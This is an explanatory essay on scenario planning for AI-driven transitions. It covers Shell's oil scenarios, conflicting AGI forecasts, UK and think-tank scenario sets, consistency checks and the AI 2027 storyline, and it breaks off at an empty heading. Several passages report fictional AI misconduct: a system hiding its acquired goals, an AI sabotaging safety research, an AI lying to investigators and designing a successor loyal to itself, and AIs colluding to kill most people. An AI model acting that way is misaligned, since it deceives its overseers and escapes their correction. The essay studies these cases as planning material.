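# Scenario planning for AI-driven societal transitions, and the choice between acting now and waiting

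## What scenario planning is, and the decision it serves

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can predict the future well enough to plan for a single outcome. Planners write several accounts of how things could go and ask how each policy they are considering would fare in each scenario. Armed forces and large companies have used the method for decades, and governments now use it for artificial intelligence (AI), as the UK did in its AI scenarios for 2030.

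Governments have to decide how to prepare for advanced AI before they know how quickly it will arrive. Suppose that within three years AI systems could do most of the work of the people who build them. A government would then want inspectors able to test the most capable models, a legal power to hold back a dangerous one, and perhaps an agreement with rival countries. Specialists take years to recruit and train, legislation is slow, and treaties are slower. If progress stalls instead, the inspectors would have little to inspect, the law would cover systems that do not exist, and a government that had gone as far as halting development would have given up real benefits for nothing. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concede that some credible forecasters put human-level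 AI only one to four years away. If those forecasters are right, much of the preparation the review recommends may come too late.

The worry centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building them takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. How fast they improve depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Better models do more of this research and speed it up, so the next models arrive sooner and do still more of it. AI systems already write code for their successors, but people disagree about what happens when they do all or nearly all of the work.

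### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to test decisions and do not offer them as forecasts, which are statements of how likely an event is or when it will happen.

A forecaster asked when AI will automate AI research gives a date and a probability, such as an even chance by 2031. Planners at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead asked whether AI agents can speed up the whole research and development process at least threefold. They allowed only yes or no, and worked out what else would follow from each answer. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China if the answer is no, because they thought AI would then probably be a lower national security priority. That inference is open to dispute, since governments have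 raced towards capabilities that neither side yet had. A minister can use the two scenarios to ask whether a testing institute would be worthwhile in each, without first estimating how likely each one is.

The odds of each scenario still matter later on. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, treats scenario planning and forecasting as complements because a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and planners can use those differences to choose which questions to forecast.

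Deep uncertainty is the condition in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model, or how to value the outcomes. All three disagreements apply to automated AI research. Forecasters give widely different dates for it and use different models. In the best-known model of the feedback loop, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, the result depends largely on how quickly AI can substitute for human researchers, which is itself disputed. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

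### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Scenario planning is usually credited to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who worked at RAND until 1961, then founded the Hudson Institute and sold his approach to corporations. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this move from defence to business. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others in France developed a form of the method at the same time. The American school came to attach probabilities to its scenarios, while the French school focused on what ought to happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, who gave the method its best-known form, did neither and required only that a scenario be plausible.

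Shell had begun in 1965 with a computerised system called Unified Planning Machinery, which projected existing trends six years ahead. Doubts about it soon arose. In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, describes how the exercise produced one world of free trade and steady growth, and another of protectionism and heavy state intervention in which politics constrained the supply of oil.

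In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) admits that the early attempts went poorly. A trial in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of the country's oil regime, into four scenarios that didn't help anyone make a decision. The first global set had the same fault. Its numbers were consistent, but the managers had no idea what to do with them.

The planners made progress when they stopped listing uncertainties and looked for what was already settled. For each oil exporter, they asked how much oil it had left and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Those with the most oil to spare would do better to leave it in the ground, so production would not keep rising to meet demand. Prices would therefore have to go up, though the timing and the response remained uncertain.

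In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to top management. One had a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other spelled out what would have to be true for business to go on as usual, and its most optimistic version needed three miracles. Explorers would have to make large finds in every oil province at once, though Shell's staff gave each province only a 30 percent chance. The producers would have to drain their reserves to suit their customers. And there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because no spare capacity would be left. A year later the planners added "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, roughly the time it takes to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off, respectively. They used these to measure regret, which is how much worse a policy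 does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. A government that prepares early for advanced AI risks the same kind of regret.

Shell's scenario planning became a legend after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973. The business magazine strategy+business credits it with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. The company's anniversary book, Shell (2013), makes the more modest claim that Shell's decision makers were "mentally prepared" in 1973 because they had already imagined the worst.

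The record supports part of this. Shell's planners described a politically caused supply disruption a year before it happened, though they had the date wrong by about two years, and they warned governments as well as their own managers. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 presentation in the months after it, and he had an incentive to give a higher figure. Other companies were also warning governments, and a BP study in the late 1960s had foreseen a supply constraint. Madureira, who examined whether anyone could have foreseen the shock, credits James Akins, an American official, as well as Wack and Newland.

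It is harder to establish whether any of this made Shell money. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. They think the scenarios helped indirectly, by making it safe to question the official view of the future. Fosbrook doubts that they changed operations at all, while Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, reads Wack's papers as evidence that they had some influence. Turnbull also found in British government archives that Shell used its scenarios to steer ministers, encouraging energy conservation partly to discourage nationalisation and interference in its business. Scenarios from a company with a stake in the outcome may therefore be meant to influence the people who receive them.

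### Why a single forecast will not do

Wack objected that forecasts are right often enough for people to trust them and then fail at the turning points. He cited five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. With AI, there is no agreed forecast to trust in the first place.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the storyline *AI 2027*, published median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", an AI able to take over all the coding work of a leading AI project. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. Other published dates fall between these or well after them. Sarma and colleagues collect several, including dates from the forecasting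 site Metaculus and from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

| Source | What the date refers to | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria, which set a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
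| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, given that AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The gap of some twenty years between the AI Futures Project and the panel is not a plain disagreement about one event. An automated coder does one job, inside an AI company. The panel's AGI has to outdo strong professionals in law, medicine, accountancy and every other desk occupation. The panel's date also carries a condition. Its members gave a median chance of 80 percent that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. Half of 80 percent is 40, so the panel's view comes to roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and its unconditional even-odds date would be later still. (The sum is rough,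 since medians across a group do not multiply exactly.)

Wording alone can change the answer a lot. The two rows from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though many readers would take the questions put to the researchers to be nearly the same. The answers are also three years old.

Even so, differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think automated coders would speed up the research that follows, so they do not expect a gap as long as 2028 to 2050 between automated coders and AGI, though one is logically possible. This is again the argument over recursive self-improvement, and a more careful definition will not settle it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

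A government that planned only for 2050 could reasonably leave most of the work to its successors, while one that planned only for 2028 would already be late. Planning for the midpoint, 2039, would mean using a date that neither group has argued for. Forecasts also change. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, so a plan built around it then would have needed rewriting several times since.

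The forecasters' record also gives little reason to pick one forecast and stick to it. One analysis found that the community's predictions in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. An earlier analysis of different AI questions was more favorable, but it also concluded that such questions tend to be harder than many others. Convergence Analysis also points to a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions, argued for months about the risk of human extinction from AI without converging.

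### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines comes from people dating different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability exists once the first system can do a task, probably inside the company that made it and perhaps unknown to outsiders. Deployment is when people build that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right.

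Years can pass between the stages. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may well move faster, since a company can release software worldwide in a day, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching. Sufficiently capable systems might also help with their own deployment. Long gaps do happen, as they did with electricity, but we can't count on one with AI.

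Planners need the distinction because different policies respond to different stages. A model that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures have to keep pace with capability. Retraining programmes can follow employment figures, which lag behind capability. Dangerous capabilities may also appear in systems that nobody would call AGI, and a policy that waits for AGI would miss them. In RAND's 2024 war games on the subject, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

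### The choices

A government that waits, gathering evidence without committing to anything, gains option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It loses if an AI capability arrives while it is still gathering evidence.

It can build capacity by recruiting people who understand frontier models, paying for independent testing and drawing up contingency plans. Building capacity doesn't restrain anyone by itself, but it costs comparatively little and is of some use however fast AI moves. That makes it the natural candidate for a robust policy, which is one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, though it may not be the best in any of them.

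Regulating now means putting binding duties on developers, such as safety tests before release, while the evidence is still incomplete. The duties are then already in force if danger comes early, but they also write today's guesses into law.

A slowdown is any measure that slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Its advocates in 2026, some of whom run AI companies, also call it pacing. A pause stops the training of more capable models for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Both allow more time for the other work, but their drawbacks are greatest when the danger is remote or rivals continue anyway.

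Companies have much the same options, with internal rules in place of legislation. Both governments and companies can also combine options. A government might build capacity while it waits, and pass a law whose strictest duties begin only when a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable event or measurement, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action or review.

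## Building a set of scenarios

Planners usually build a set of scenarios in eight steps. They specify the decision and the year they are planning for, list the factors that could affect the decision, and pick out the critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows. They then give each uncertainty a few possible states, combine the states, and discard inconsistent combinations. Finally, they choose a small, contrasting set and write each one up as a story.

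The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a detailed example of a government building a set of AI scenarios. The office, which helps British departments plan for the long term, published its five scenarios in June 2026 as a common baseline for policy across government.

### From the decision to the uncertainties

The office fixed the horizon at 2030 but did not tie the scenarios to a particular decision. It wanted one set that every department could use, and it asks policy teams to work out what each scenario would mean in their own field. A department that stops at the published stories could find them as hard to use as Shell's managers found their first global set. For example, a minister deciding whether to fund a testing institute needs to know how much warning the inspectors would get and who would own the models. The unemployment rate, which the UK scenarios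 discuss at length, matters much less to that choice.

The office also left any UK government action out of the scenarios. If a scenario already included a new safety law, nobody could use it to find out what the law would change.

CFG has published a fuller account of how it chose its factors. Its team began with 25, keeping those that could alter a big decision, such as where billions in AI investment go. It then cut the list to nine by looking for factors that were as independent of one another as possible, since listing two factors that always move together counts one uncertainty twice. The team dropped a global recession because it would act mainly by depriving AI developers of money, and job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work on its own.

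The British office did the opposite with job losses. In 2023 it had treated them as part of adoption, meaning how widely people use AI. After comments from reviewers, it made them a separate uncertainty, because a company can use AI heavily and keep its staff. This raised the number of critical uncertainties from five to six.

Each factor then needs a set of possible states. CFG used yes-or-no thresholds. For example, a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors. Anyone can check a threshold like that, but it treats an eleven-month lead the same as no lead. The Government Office for Science used a scale from 1 to 5 and described only the two ends in words. The ends are plausible extremes for 2030, so they are closer together than they sound. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

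### The five UK scenarios

The table gives the two ends of each scale in brief, with the score that each scenario's narrative carries.

| Critical uncertainty | 1 means | 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything cognitive | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
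| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier | Many compete, and anyone can afford access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control; misuse is severe | AI acts as intended; misuse is rarer and milder | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | Regular use, but uneven and with little autonomy | AI runs throughout the economy with wide autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
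| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces them | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

These scores are rough. Access in Slow Burn is 2 in the office's annex but 3 in the narrative, and cooperation in Augmented Growth is about 4 in the chart but 5 in the narrative.

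Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability score for different reasons. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of compute and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs. Employers are wary of letting AI act alone, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run or alter it. Criminals remove the safeguards, and rogue systems cause service outages. AI does more damage in this scenario than in Augmented Growth, where it is considerably more capable, so a government that tracked only capability would misjudge the harm.

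In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still direct and check the work, unemployment is stable, and allied countries have agreed on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and employers replace staff outright. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The fall in their spending cancels almost all the growth expected from the technology, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

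Take-Off is the scenario with recursive self-improvement. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the United States and China race each other, and developers neglect safety. The leading system acquired goals of its own during training and hides them while it runs critical infrastructure. Unemployment rises above recession levels, but the economy still grows fast because investment and spending by the rich hold up demand.

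The office narrowed its scenarios to these five in 2023. It began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. Its analysts checked every outcome against every other and discarded the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts helped build that first set, which the office did not publish until April 2025.

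For the 2026 edition, the office kept most of the themes, rewrote the stories and changed several scores. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because the office no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint outright. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and the office cut its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would describe a slowdown. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because the office reasoned that mass job losses require most firms to be using AI. The biggest change was to "AI on a Knife Edge", now called Take-Off. It absorbed a second scenario about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend, and its safety score dropped from 4 to 1. The merger made room for a new scenario, Augmented Growth.

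### Two axes or many parameters

A quicker method keeps only two uncertainties. Planners pair each extreme of one with each extreme of the other, which gives four scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a computer-science paper on automating the process, says workshops often use this method.

CFG's *The future of AI* arranges its scenarios along two axes. One is whether automated research makes capabilities grow fast or progress is gradual, and the other is whether a single dominant actor leads development or several compete. Two axes give only four combinations, but the set has five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG built the set from its nine factors and offers the axes as a guide for readers.

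Speed is the easier of the two to fill in. CFG assumes that the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth tapering later in all five. CFG warns that compute is only a proxy for capability, which also depends on better algorithms and data. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident partway through sharply slows the growth in training compute.

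The scenarios are harder to place by how concentrated AI development is. Plateau belongs at the decentralised end, and Arms Race has rival American and Chinese projects. Big AI leans towards the centralised end, though a few companies rather than one control its market. Take-off has no fixed position, because CFG gave it an ending with developers spread around the world after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open models.

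People can remember and argue about a two-axis set of scenarios without notes, but everything else has to fit around the axes. Shell's unsuccessful trial in France used two axes. If the British office had used CFG's two axes, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would have had the same speed and differed only in how many companies lead. The grid would not show whether people keep their jobs, which an employment minister would want to know.

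Convergence Analysis favours building scenarios from strategic parameters, which are features of the world that largely determine which AI policies are necessary or workable. Planners can use as many parameters as the question needs. The economist Anton Korinek and the AI company Anthropic each used a single parameter with three values. Korinek's was the time until AGI, and Anthropic's was the difficulty of making AI safe. Combining the two produces nine scenarios, which is still few enough for a planner to think through a policy in each.

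Working through every combination by hand becomes impractical at around four to six parameters. Convergence Analysis reviews a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, who chose five parameters and faced 486 combinations. They instead examined the law against each parameter separately, which kept the work manageable but hid any effect that depends on two parameters together. For example, Convergence Analysis notes that a planner might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, other things being equal. But if safety turns out to be easy, the benefits of AGI may outweigh its dangers, and the same planner might want it sooner. Missing such interactions is a serious problem when deciding whether to slow AI down, because that decision depends on them.

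Kilian and colleagues went much further, with 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. This reduced a very wide range of possibilities to a set small enough to read. But the clusters describe what experts expect, and the reason for using scenarios was that those expectations are unreliable.

### Checking for consistency

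Six factors with three states each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations. That is too many to read as separate stories, so planners instead judge whether two states from different factors can occur together. Six factors make 15 pairs, each with nine pairings of states, so there are 135 judgements to make. Each pairing that planners rule out eliminates the 81 combinations that contain it. This is the core of morphological analysis, which both the British office and CFG used.

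Planners can rule out a pairing because it is impossible, implausible or uninteresting to them, but leaving out a plausible one can bias their test of a policy. CFG dropped the case in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so to keep the set small and useful to policymakers, and says the case is not unlikely. If planners tested a ban on releasing such models only in scenarios where people misuse them, the ban would look better than it should. Planners can also easily mislabel a pairing. By CFG's own definitions, the code it prints for this discarded case describes the opposite one, in which the guardrails against misuse fail.

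Cross-impact balance is a more demanding check. For each state of each factor, experts score how strongly it pushes every other factor towards each of that factor's states, typically from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out the rule. Call the combination z, with factor i in state zᵢ. The support for state l of factor j is the sum of the pushes from all the other factors:

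θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), over every i other than j

The combination is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has at least as much support as any other state: θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every l.

This example uses three factors with two states each: AI progress (fast or slow), cooperation between governments (high or low) and the security of AI systems (good or poor). The scores below are made up for illustration. A positive score means that the row factor's first state pushes the column factor towards its first state, and the row factor's second state pushes it equally hard towards its second.

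| Push from | On progress | On cooperation | On security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | – | −1 | −1 |
| Cooperation | −2 | – | +2 |
| Security | +1 | +2 | – |

The −2 means that cooperating governments have less reason to race, so progress slows, while rivalry speeds it up. Fast progress strains cooperation and leaves security work behind. Shared standards improve security. Good security makes cooperation easier and gives developers the confidence to continue.

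The combination of fast progress, high cooperation and good security fails. High cooperation subtracts 2 from the total for progress and good security adds 1, which gives −1. That total supports slow progress, but the combination includes fast progress. The next table shows the totals for all eight combinations. A positive total supports fast, high or good, and a negative total supports slow, low or poor.

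| Progress | Cooperation | Security | Total on progress | Total on cooperation | Total on security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | High | Good | −1 | +1 | +1 | Fails on progress |
| Fast | High | Poor | −3 | −3 | +1 | Fails on all three |
| Fast | Low | Good | +3 | +1 | −3 | Fails on cooperation and security |
| Fast | Low | Poor | +1 | −3 | −3 | Survives |
| Slow | High | Good | −1 | +3 | +3 | Survives |
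| Slow | High | Poor | −3 | −1 | +3 | Fails on cooperation and security |
| Slow | Low | Good | +3 | +3 | −1 | Fails on all three |
| Slow | Low | Poor | +1 | −1 | −1 | Fails on progress |

The two combinations that survive are an unsafe race and a slow, cooperative world. This result is sensitive to the scores. If cooperation slows progress by 1 instead of 2, the two combinations that failed on progress alone become ties, and four survive. If good security makes cooperation harder instead of easier, with a score of −2, none survive. That reversal is plausible, since the Government Office for Science itself notes that poor security could mobilise countries to cooperate.

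Failing the check makes a combination unstable, but does not make it impossible. A government would probably most like to reach fast progress with high cooperation and good security. That combination fails because none of the scored influences would sustain it, though a policy might. Planners who discard every unstable future may therefore discard the ones that policy is meant to bring about. Ross and Ross also caution that a consistent combination can still make an incoherent story, and that the standard method, which looks for stable states, does not model sudden breaks with the past.

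### Scenarios written by machines

Cross-impact scoring takes a lot of expert time. Ross and Ross applied it to Germany's energy transition with 15 factors of three states each, which gave 1,890 scores to agree on and more than 14 million combinations. They had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, do the scoring by simulating a panel of five experts. They instructed it to have the experts argue and not agree too quickly, and to give a confidence grade with every score. The researchers then simulated 10,000 paths to 2050, adding random disturbances. A second panel, of ten simulated stakeholders, compared four candidate paths and chose one that reaches net-zero emissions with a limited role for hydrogen.

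In this proof of concept, which had not been peer reviewed, most of the paths moved towards net zero by 2050. That result follows from the scores the model supplied, so it is not independent evidence about Germany. In the chosen path, climate policy tightens only in 2045 because of a random draw in the simulation, but a reader of the finished story could easily mistake that timing for a considered view about politics. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, but a patient reader can trace where each step came from, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. Five voices from one model may still share the same blind spots, and Ross and Ross suggest that a panel of different models could replace them.

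Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid language models, arguing that the stories they write read smoothly but often contradict themselves. Their program, Polyscene, takes a list of actors and permitted events and works out every outcome that a limited number of events can reach. To test it on the past, they started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Polyscene produced eight narratives, which together put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three wars had broken out among the six countries by the start of 2026, all between pairs that the narratives had put at war.

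Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars about 2 percent of the time. But an informed person in 2021 would not have picked at random, and the researchers chose the countries and the permitted events after the wars had happened. In a second test, on shipping, the set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, which were what mattered to a manufacturer.

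*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of workplace AI agents, used an OpenAI model to generate 8,356 short risk scenarios. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation, giving an average of 3.70 out of 5 for usefulness. A Gemini model rated the whole collection and gave an average of 3.38. The ratings suggest that models can produce passable raw material in bulk, but they don't measure whether the scenarios improved anyone's decisions. A short description of a workplace risk is also much easier to write than a consistent account of a whole society in 2030.

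### How sets go wrong

People who receive a range of scenarios tend to look for the one in the middle and treat it as the forecast. In the UK set, Augmented Growth is easy to read this way because it combines middling capability with an economic boom and the best security and cooperation scores of the five scenarios. The office added it partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, but a department could adopt it as its plan without deciding to. Planners can guard against this by using it alongside Transformation Economy, which has the same capability score but ends with unemployment at recession levels.

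A set can also have too little spread. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual tests for a single scenario, which should be plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging. They also list a test for the whole set, whose scenarios should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case. Adding up the gaps between two UK scenarios' scores across the six rows gives a crude measure of how different they are, with a maximum of 24. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 apart. Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the closest pair, are only 8 apart, though most of that gap is in capability and security, where a difference matters a great deal.

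The gaps in the set are more troubling than the near-duplicates. Capability reaches 5 only in Take-Off, where security and cooperation are both at 1. The UK set therefore has no future in which governments are still cooperating when extremely capable AI arrives, or in which they agree to slow down before it does. Anyone weighing a pause would want to examine both. CFG's Diplomacy comes closer, since a major incident slows development. The Government Office for Science concedes that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. Law, public distrust or a shortage of compute could limit use even as capability grows, and fewer people would then lose their jobs than in the scenarios.

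Social change is the easiest thing to leave out of a set of scenarios because it is hard to score. None of the six UK uncertainties is about society as such, and the office lists loneliness, inequality, job quality and education among the subjects that departments may need to develop for themselves. It also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. CFG considered a public backlash, which it defined as more than 70 percent of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut AI progress down completely, but left it out of its nine core factors because it would act through other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid double counting. But a pause may well depend on public pressure, so a planner studying a pause should include backlash as a factor.

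Scenario sets also go out of date. CFG stopped updating its content in April 2025, and in its Plateau scenario a shortage of investment is holding back larger models by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200 percent in 2025. Progress could still stall, but the cause would have to be something other than a shortage of investment.

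### Whether the method improves decisions

Scenario planning is meant to counter tunnel vision, in which people consider only familiar futures, and anchoring, in which they stay too close to their first assumption. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that it does so as mixed. They are promoting an automated replacement for scenario workshops, so they have some reason to dwell on the workshops' faults, but Frith and Tapinos (2020), who don't have that interest, reached a similar conclusion. In *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, they found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, and that robust evidence for the recommended features is rare.

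The European Environment Agency gathered 52 studies that evaluate scenario work but still found too little research on how scenarios influence policy. It did find that well-made scenarios can fail because the information is irrelevant to the people who receive it, key people don't support the exercise, or the organisation has no routine way to use the results. A better consistency check would not fix any of these problems. Shell's planners faced the same difficulty after their 1972 presentation.

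The British office says that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and keep asking for them. This is evidence of demand, though it comes from the office that produces the scenarios. Showing an effect on decisions would require comparing teams that planned with scenarios against similar teams that planned without them, and tracking what each team did. That is feasible for small choices with quick results, but national AI policy takes years to show results, and a country can't go through the same decade both with and without scenarios.

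The case for the method therefore rests mostly on its logic and on practitioners' testimony. That is probably enough to justify the expense, since a few workshops cost very little compared with the policies they inform, but not to justify trusting a policy merely because it did well in one set of five scenarios.

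## Detailed single storylines and role-play exercises

Planners can also write a single detailed storyline instead of a set of scenarios, following one path month by month with dates and figures that anyone can check later. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts from 2029. A detailed storyline would also have to specify which company builds that AI, who finds out, and what they do the following month.

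The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter storyline that got many things wrong but anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out events in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 estimates that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower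 than depicted.

The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' most likely single year for AGI when the storyline came out. Their medians were later because the remaining probability was spread over many later years. Eli Lifland, the second author, had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

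### From Agent-1 to the vote

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story's central number is the progress multiplier, which measures how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms with AI than it would without. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | Event | Multiplier |
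|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top experts at running experiments, and OpenBrain keeps it in-house | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
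| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress. The other half comes from added compute, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. The scenario also assumes steeply diminishing returns to coding labor. In March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold, but the multiplier reaches only 4.

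Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and, outside a few checkable areas, could not distinguish honest answers from those that only looked honest. The older models that monitor Agent-4 find that adding random noise to it improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

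In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The story splits in two when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by being extremely useful to them. China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause development. The President refuses because America is winning. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace between the two countries and merge into a single system, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

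In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that people can read but is much less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. OpenBrain's lead shrinks, so in November the President forces five trailing American companies to sell it most of their compute, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up in December. By January 2028 researchers have built an aligned successor. Humans survive and prosper, and a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI.

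The slowdown delays superintelligence by four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The short delay is enough only because the researchers find a training method that works almost at once.

The authors wrote the race ending first, asking at each step what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely route to an outcome in which humans stay in control, and found this harder because they had to begin from a difficult situation. They prefer the choice to slow down, but they don't recommend the rest of that path. A government should therefore not treat the slowdown ending as evidence that a pause of a few months would be enough.

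### Checking the story against events

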